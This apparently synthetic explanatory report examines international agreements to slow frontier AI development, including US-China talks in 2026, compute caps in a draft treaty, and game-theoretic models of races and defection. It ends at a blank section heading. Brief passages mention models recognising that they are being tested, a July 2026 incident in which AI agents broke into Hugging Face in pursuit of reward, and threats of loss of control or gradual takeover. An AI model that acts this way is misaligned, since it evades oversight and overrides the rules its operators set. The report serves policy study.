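# International agreements to control frontier AI when some actors gain from an unregulated race

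## What would an agreement on frontier AI control, and what exists so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. An international agreement on frontier AI would commit states to limit or slow that work, and the states would in turn bind the firms that do it. The usual reason for wanting an agreement is that firms and governments racing to develop AI as fast as possible may build systems that nobody yet knows how to control, or that shift the military balance before anyone can adjust. The alternative, pacing, holds development to a speed that safety work can match. As of December 2026, the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

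### Who builds frontier AI, and why chips are the point of control

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some months behind. The leader is the party with the more capable AI, the follower is the party behind it, and the capability gap is the distance between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged about seven months since 2023. Both figures are roughly a year old, and neither can account for systems that companies keep private.

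A gap of that size is long enough to be worth keeping, but too short for the leader to stop alone for long without losing its place. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, admit that their proposal would give up the American lead. They also expect that a halt by the two countries would not be enough without enforcement elsewhere, because the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

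Most proposals try to control compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the automated process that forms a model out of data, and researchers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick, or researchers, who can change countries. They are expensive, a frontier model needs thousands of them, and their supply chain has few producers, so inspectors can count them. However, algorithms and data keep improving, so a model trained next year will be more capable than one trained today with the same number of operations. A fixed cap on compute will therefore allow more capable models over time.

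### The kinds of limit on offer

The strictest proposals cap the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty text of this type, with two thresholds. Under it, states would forbid anyone to gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If half of that capacity goes to useful work, 16 chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

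| Size of training run | Rule in the Scher draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than four years |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times. Either way, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could cross the lower threshold within weeks, so that threshold depends on people obeying the law. The ban above the upper threshold is also physically harder to break, because a violator would have to link many small clusters or hide a large one to finish training in a useful time.

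The ban would stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and that a threshold set too high could be disastrous. Because better algorithms would make the cap less effective, they also propose that states restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the arrangement, which also provides for measures against states that don't join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgone benefits,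 losses to industry and financial markets, exposure of sensitive information to inspectors, and some openings for authoritarian abuse.

A milder approach makes development conditional on safety tests. A developer could train or release a stronger system once it had shown that the system lacked certain dangerous abilities, or that its safeguards held. If the systems turn out to be safe, such a rule restricts developers little, which makes it easier to sign. But the parties must agree on what counts as failing and let someone in to check, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary in Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A rule that only sets conditions for release would not limit what a laboratory does with a model before then.

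Other proposals would limit the pace of AI development. Governments could require a waiting period between generations of models, or set a ceiling that rises on a schedule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This is easier for a leader to accept than a fixed cap, because everyone slows together and the leader stays ahead. A follower may dislike it for the same reason. Compliance is also hard to check, because an inspector can count chips but cannot easily see when a company began using a new model in its own research.

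### Payoffs, defection and equilibrium

A party that promises to respect any limit may do better by breaking the promise. Suppose two bakery owners on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. Each owner's payoff, or what an outcome is worth to them overall, combines the week's takings with the value of a day off. If both close, each gets 3. If both open, they split roughly the same total trade and lose their day off, so each gets 2. If only one opens, that owner gets 4 and the other gets 1.

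If the owners agree to close, either can raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by opening anyway. This is defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. An owner who expects her rival to open should open too, since 2 is better than 1. Both therefore open. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agreement to close on Sundays would have been mutually beneficial, meaning that it would have left every party better off, by its own judgment, than the race.

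Whether both bakers want an agreement to close on Sundays depends on their payoffs. If one has a crowd of student customers who buy only on Sundays, and so gets 3.5 when both shops open, she does better that way than when both close. She then doesn't want the agreement, even if her rival would keep it. Much of the dispute over AI treaties is about whether Washington and Beijing would both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

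### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former officials told Chow that the talks would themselves be useful to Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

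President Trump was not seeking limits on AI when he arrived at that month's Washington summit. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) quoted his post from the morning of the talks, which said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". The summit nevertheless produced two commitments. The countries established a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments published the commitments, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two texts side by side. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI and said "in November".

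A channel of this kind could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It does not restrict what either government builds, and it works only if both are willing to report their own failures. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described the proposed system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. This was still unexplained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the channel's staffing and the consequences of an alert were not public either.

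Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, pointed out the same gap in a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It said they should define a major risk and settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to do so. With those terms, using the channel would start to resemble an obligation.

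It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but on 24 November Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' meeting was not the exchange. Neither government is known to have announced a result.

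### Statements of principle

The Shenzhen meeting did produce statements about AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

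A day later Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, including his statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The evidence for this understanding is thin. It rests on one participant's description, and Xinhua's report of the meeting mentioned no military commitment. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its effect would depend heavily on what "major" means and on whether an officer who approves a machine's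 recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved. Even a precise version would govern only how armed forces use AI and would not restrict the training of stronger systems.

Britain wants to propose similar principles to a larger group of countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If states made disclosure and independent checks compulsory, these measures would go beyond anything Washington and Beijing have accepted. The compact is still a proposal, and its announced subjects do not include a cap on training.

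### Binding limits, and whether they need a crisis

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit on the development of frontier AI. The White House Accord of September, which American companies signed, is voluntary and places no duty on any other state. The binding restrictions on compute between the two countries are export controls that the United States has imposed on China. According to BigGo Finance, the United States announced further curbs on Chinese access to advanced American AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls and the Scher draft both rely on controlling compute, but export controls are meant to hold a rival back, and they give Beijing a reason to suspect that any American plan for counting chips has the same purpose. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said that he would not allow strong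 regulation designed to suppress AI.

Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, has argued that binding coordination is close to impossible without a crisis. In the bakery example, suppose a frightening accident lowered the payoff from a shared race from 2 to 0 and changed nothing else. Each side would still get 4 by racing while its rival held back, rather than 3 by also holding back, so each would still have a reason to cheat on an agreement. Restraint would become stable only if each side also feared the system it would build alone enough to push the 4 below 3. An accident would probably have that effect if it convinced both governments that nobody could control such systems, but might not if it looked like the result of a rival's carelessness.

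The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, was more open in its assessment before the September summit. In the headline of *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), it also advised against counting them out, at a time when worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Events since then partly support both institutes. Between May and November, public alarm, rather than a catastrophe, moved the two governments from agreeing to talk to sharing some wording about human control. But Chatham House's claim is about binding coordination, and there was no counterexample to it that year.

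If governments wait for a crisis, they may lose the means to verify a treaty before they find the will to agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they include a staged version that starts from present conditions. They also warn that the longer governments delay, the more chips will spread and the bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen. The incident channel may therefore matter more than its vague terms suggest. Yuyuan Tantian argued that understanding how the risks develop requires a record of cases, which in turn requires reports. If the two governments did report their failures to each other, they might learn from small accidents some of what Chatham House expects them to learn only from a large one.

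## When would every party be better off with an agreement than in a race?

An agreement makes every party better off if each prefers shared restraint to what would happen without the agreement. Two states have four outcomes to rank: both hold back, both race, only the first races, or only the second races. The bakers in the earlier example ranked racing alone highest, which made their deal hard to keep. Governments may rank the outcomes differently, and their rankings determine what kind of agreement would work.

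### Four situations and their remedies

| Situation | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Evidence that racing is dangerous |
| Trust problem | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Assurance that the other side is holding back |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Inspection, and penalties larger than the gain from cheating |
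| One side wants the race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | Better terms for that side, or pressure on it |

The numbers are one side's payoffs, and only their order matters. The last row shows the payoffs of the side that wants the race. Its rival may have any of the rankings in the other rows.

In a harmony game, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because it expects racing to end badly for itself, so a treaty adds little. The danger is that a government underestimates the risk and races by mistake, so published test results and accident reports would do more good than inspectors.

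Game theorists call the trust problem a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a rabbit. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both equilibria. Neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, so an agreement needs no punishments, but each side has to be confident enough that the other is complying.

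The bakers face a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance does not remove the temptation to cheat, so the agreement needs a way to detect violations and penalize them heavily. If one side prefers the race even to an agreement that everyone keeps, it would refuse to sign, however good the inspections were.

Governments that mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a trust problem will sign a treaty that somebody breaks, while those that make the opposite mistake may never try for a treaty they could have kept.

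### A model of two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, trace formal work on AI races to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper, competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. The 2016 model assumed that the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields.

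Each state in their model either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Five quantities determine what each should do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage, and is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
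- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- The uncertainty, σ (sigma), sets how loosely the gap determines who wins.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)), which is 50% when the two are level. If only one races, it gains 1 − s, or 0.15, measured on the same scale as the gap. With σ = 0.1, that gain raises a 50% chance of winning to about 82%.

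If two equal states with W = 1 both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C after allowing for the risk. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.59. Above that level, neither state wants to break a mutual pause.

Now suppose the rival is racing. A state that pauses still has an 18% chance of a safe win but bears the rival's risk the rest of the time, so it expects 0.18 − 0.12C. By racing too, it would expect 0.425 − 0.15C. Without the rounding, pausing becomes the better reply only when C exceeds about 8.86. Between 1.59 and 8.86, then, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. The payoffs at three values of C show the change:

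| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Trust problem |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony |

The appendix gives the thresholds for any gap. Write q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here. A state should answer a pause with a pause when C exceeds

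W × (1 − e^(−B)) × q / (1 − s) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival when C exceeds

s × W × (e^B − 1) × q / (1 − s) − 1.

With the values above, these come to 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. A larger gap lowers q for the leader and raises it for the follower. At a gap of 0.2, the leader wins an equal contest 88% of the time, which gives four thresholds:

| Gap of 0.2 | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
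|---|---|---|
| Leader | C above −0.38 (always) | C above 1.35 |
| Follower | C above 3.56 | C above 16.38 |

If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, whatever the other does. The leader can pause and still win 62% of the time because its lead of 0.2 exceeds the 0.15 that the follower gains by racing. The leader's expected payoff is about 0.51 and the follower's is 0.21. If both paused, the leader's would rise to 0.88 and the follower's would fall to 0.12.

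The follower is a race beneficiary here, meaning an actor that prefers the unregulated race to the agreement on offer. It prefers the race only because its rival is holding back, and would be worse off if both raced, with an expected payoff of −0.20. The leader would gain 0.37 from a mutual pause, about four times the 0.09 the follower would lose, so both could come out ahead if the leader could transfer part of its gain to the follower.

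### How far to trust the numbers

Under the model's equations, both states do better in a mutual pause than in a mutual race whenever C is at least zero. This is because Roussel and colleagues define a pause as making the contest safe without ending it, so one state still wins and the leader keeps its lead. A treaty such as the Scher draft would instead give up the American lead. If an agreement gave both sides an even chance, the leader in the example would get 0.50, slightly less than the 0.51 it expects without one. Preserving the order of the contestants makes an agreement much more attractive to the leader and correspondingly less attractive to the follower.

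The thresholds are also sensitive to the inputs. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces them to 0.81 and 5.91. Restraint is therefore easier when the prize is smaller or the result is harder to predict. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which state reaches superintelligence first. They describe it instead as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

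The 15% risk is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave disasters of this magnitude at least a 10% chance. Those surveys concern advanced AI in general, not the added danger of racing. If racing carried a 5% risk, the cost needed to keep a mutual pause stable at parity would rise to 2.93.

The largest unknown is the value of C. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of government safety institutes to show that concern about AI has risen since 2023, but this evidence does not establish whether Washington or Beijing puts C above or below 1.59. They themselves judge that there is limited room for a moratorium at present. The model also provides no way to convert the American lead of roughly seven months into a gap of 0.2 or any other size.

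### Does restraint help if the other side races?

Other models differ on this point, and the difference affects their conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two identical countries developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first.

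Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they have a trust problem. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Each country gets 6 from mutual restraint. Cheating yields 6.6 if c is 1 but only 4.6 if c is 3, so restraint is stable in the second case.

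This model never reaches harmony, however large c becomes, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, assume that one reckless country is enough to bring the full cost on everyone, so once one country accelerates, the danger is the same whether or not the other does. In the Roussel model, a cautious state that wins ends the danger, so holding back alone can make sense. The models differ on whether the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat any dangerous ones that came later. A careful leader protects everybody if it would, but otherwise only slows itself down.

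Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would have no reason to race to superintelligence if it trusted its rival to hold back. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers of racing: a rival might go to war to stop the project, the builder might lose control of a system able to overpower any army, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow democracy at home.

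They therefore conclude that verification can be far from perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 1 from a mutual race, 2 from racing alone and 0 from holding back alone. A side should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This depends on mutual restraint being worth so much more than racing. In the Roussel model at parity, the required confidence is about 20% when C is 5 but 79% when C is 2. So two governments that both faced a trust problem could still need quite good inspection.

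A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has a simpler test. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either wins or brings about doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. The fear of losing does not affect these thresholds, because the state expects its rival not to build.

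In the Roussel model, the fear of defeat matters because a paused rival may still win. A halt and a delay therefore create different incentives, because a halt removes the danger of defeat while it lasts, but during a delay each side can still worry about who will be ahead when it ends.

The post also allows for a side that prefers to race. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, and the leader has an 80% chance of arriving first. If the risk of doom is 3%, the leader expects about 3.1 from a race that both sides join and 0 from a mutual halt, so it rejects the treaty. The follower expects −8.5 from the race. The leader would accept a halt only if the risk of doom rose above about 6%. Either side may therefore refuse an agreement, the follower because a pause would preserve its rival's lead and the leader because a halt would remove its chance to win.

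### The case for racing

Advocates of racing deny that an agreement would leave their country better off. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes their argument, reconstructs it as four claims: very powerful AI is feasible soon, control of it would bring a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Both sides accept that such AI is feasible but dispute the other claims.

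Some people have suggested that a lead in AI would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. Dario Amodei, who now favours a waiting period between models, wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

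Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the advantage may depend on the size of the lead. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one stuck at level 15 but not one slightly behind. Large leads may also be hard to get. Pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it, followers can train their models on the output of the leader's models, and AI companies are not secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A rival about to lose could resort to sabotage or missiles.

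The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very large lead in AI would cancel nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a state planning to disarm a nuclear power could never test the attack in reality, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks.

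The advocates' best answer is that AI may speed up AI research, turning a lead of months into one nobody can close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this speedup may already be visible in coding agents' work at AI companies. That makes the premise stronger than it was in 2025, although a rival that stole the leader's model would still close much of the gap.

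Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise, even if true, is a reason not to race. A state could avoid provoking an attack only if its rival did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win. If the rival did not grasp the stakes, there would be nobody to race against. Hiding data centres of the necessary size would be very hard. A rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that no time was left for safety. This is a strong argument against expecting a comfortable American victory, but it may overstate the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research, though they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

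**The rival will not stop.** *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for a treaty on safety "fanciful". After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. It argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

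Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has loosened its controls on some of the chips it could have kept from China. But if American officials keep saying there is a race, the Chinese government may feel that it has to join.

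Neither the absence of a visible state project in China nor Alibaba's spending shows whether China would accept limits. The American Enterprise Institute's point is an argument against stopping alone, which few supporters of a treaty recommend.

Some argue that their own side's victory would be safer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published the claim that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance" and uses it for authoritarian control. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would also help with safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, because the leader can use part of it to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength.

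Advocates of speed also argue that earlier AI would bring earlier cures and faster growth. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study and to help with research, in which case slowing AI would slow safety work too. In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can only guess at each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but rivals who fear theft have good reason to be secretive.

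Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety research benefits from better models but don't think this supports racing. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are useful only to a developer that can stop when a model fails them, and a developer in a race has given up much of its ability to stop. Technical research also wouldn't address other dangers, such as misuse by the people in control, a preventive war, or a gradual transfer of power to machines as competitors let them make more decisions. Societies need time to deal with these dangers, and legislation is slow even when everyone agrees.

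Rendall and colleagues find Aschenbrenner's plan for a healthy lead incomplete. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then, without unacceptable losses, either force Beijing to accept the safety regime Washington prefers or overthrow the Chinese government. It would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. A lead could improve safety only if the country holding it chose to use the extra time to make AI safer, and the fear that justified the race would make that choice difficult. Still, Aschenbrenner's argument shows why a large lead is better for safety than a narrow one if there is going to be a race anyway.

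The dangers of a race can make an agreement more valuable without making it easier to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view of those who advocate racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 to reflect the dangers. Each side still does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. To remove this temptation, they need their other arguments, that the prize is smaller than it looks and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They are also unsure whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would.

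In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a position between the two camps. They advise the United States to prepare to survive whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win it or restrict its pace. This could include making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. The United States could take such measures without a partner, and they would also make defeat less frightening. In the Roussel model, this amounts to a lower W, which makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

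### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Evidence could in principle settle several of these disagreements, including how likely a hurried developer is to lose control, how much speed it gains by neglecting safety, whether a lead of a few months can become decisive, and what China intends. Some evidence is already available. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as a case of AI systems knowingly violating rules in pursuit of reward. The incident makes failures of control harder to dismiss, but it does little to show how likely a catastrophe is.

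Governments could also agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will build, since 10% is less than 20%. A government that considers extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance should refrain, assuming China would keep control of what it built.

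In the Roussel model, this judgment is part of C. At W = 1, a C of zero means a rival's victory is as bad as losing control, and a C of 2 means the step from subordination to catastrophe is twice as large as the step from victory to subordination. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a C below zero, which makes racing best for equal states at the 15% risk in the worked example. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

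Whose interests count is also a question of values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in terms of national self-interest. Someone who thinks the United States should race for the good of the world must also argue that an American victory would be much better for people elsewhere. That claim combines a prediction about how Americans would use the power they gained with a judgment about whether anyone should have it.

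### What these models leave out

In their basic form, Roussel's and Abraham's models have each government choose once, simultaneously, with full knowledge of the payoffs. Real governments can watch, respond and try again, and repeated play can sustain bargains that a single round cannot. Governments also have more options than racing or pausing. Roussel and colleagues expect that continuing development with more safety work would be the best choice under some conditions, and most of the milder proposals for pacing take this approach. Root (2026) analyzes a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

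Different beliefs may do the most damage. Suppose two equal states face the payoffs of the Roussel model with W = 1, and one government puts C at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would have honoured a mutual pause, but its best reply to a race is to race as well. Yet each government, by its own estimate of C, would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Persuading the sceptic would achieve more here than a better inspection system, because the sceptic would race whatever inspectors found in the worried country.

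Agreement probably becomes harder with more than two players. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational, and a third state could overtake two that had paused. The researchers also treat each country as a single actor, but a political party facing an election, or a company whose value depends on the race, may want something its country does not.

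## Who gains from an unregulated race?

Companies and smaller states can have a great deal at stake in an AI race. Those that refuse or break an agreement have different reasons for doing so, so a measure that works on one kind of opponent may have no effect on another.

### Four ways to stand in the way

A party tempted to cheat prefers the agreement to the race but would do even better by secretly breaking it. A free rider also wants the agreement to exist but prefers not to join, so it avoids the burdens without breaking a promise. A holdout would accept the present terms if it had to but delays in the hope of better ones. A race beneficiary would reject the terms on offer even if everybody else complied.

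| Actor | Ranking, from best to worst | What might change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Party tempted to cheat | Cheating in secret; everyone complying; the race | A high enough chance of getting caught |
| Free rider | Staying outside while others comply; joining; the race | A cost for staying outside |
| Holdout | Better terms; present terms; the race | A final offer it believes |
| Race beneficiary | The race; present terms | Different terms, compensation or a new view of the danger |

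Holdouts and race beneficiaries are hard to tell apart because both refuse to sign and complain about the terms. A negotiator who mistakes a race beneficiary for a holdout will wait in vain for it to sign, while one who mistakes a holdout for a race beneficiary will make needless concessions.

The payoffs below are invented. They show how an agreement can be good for the group and still have a determined opponent.

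| Invented payoffs | Race | Agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Follower | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Chip supplier | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | +4 |

The agreement raises the total from 12 to 16, yet the supplier opposes it because its own payoff falls from 5 to 2.

Suppose the leader would get 10 by cheating undetected, but only 4 if it were discovered and the race resumed. Cheating then benefits the leader only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Good inspection can remove this temptation and reassure the follower, but it cannot win over the supplier, which is worse off than in a race even when everyone keeps the agreement. Better verification gives the supplier more reason to object, because its expected payoff is 3.5 if the agreement has an even chance of collapsing into a race, but only 2 if inspectors make the agreement certain to hold.

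A chip supplier does not sign treaties, but its home government might. If that government gave the supplier's payoff the same weight as its own, it would subtract the supplier's loss of 3 from its own gain. The leading state's gain from the agreement would fall from 4 to 1 if the supplier were based there, and the follower's would fall from 3 to zero if it were based there instead. A third state with no other interest in the agreement would oppose it. The leader's and follower's own gains total 7, more than enough to compensate the supplier, but someone would have to arrange the payment.

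### Chip suppliers and their biggest customers

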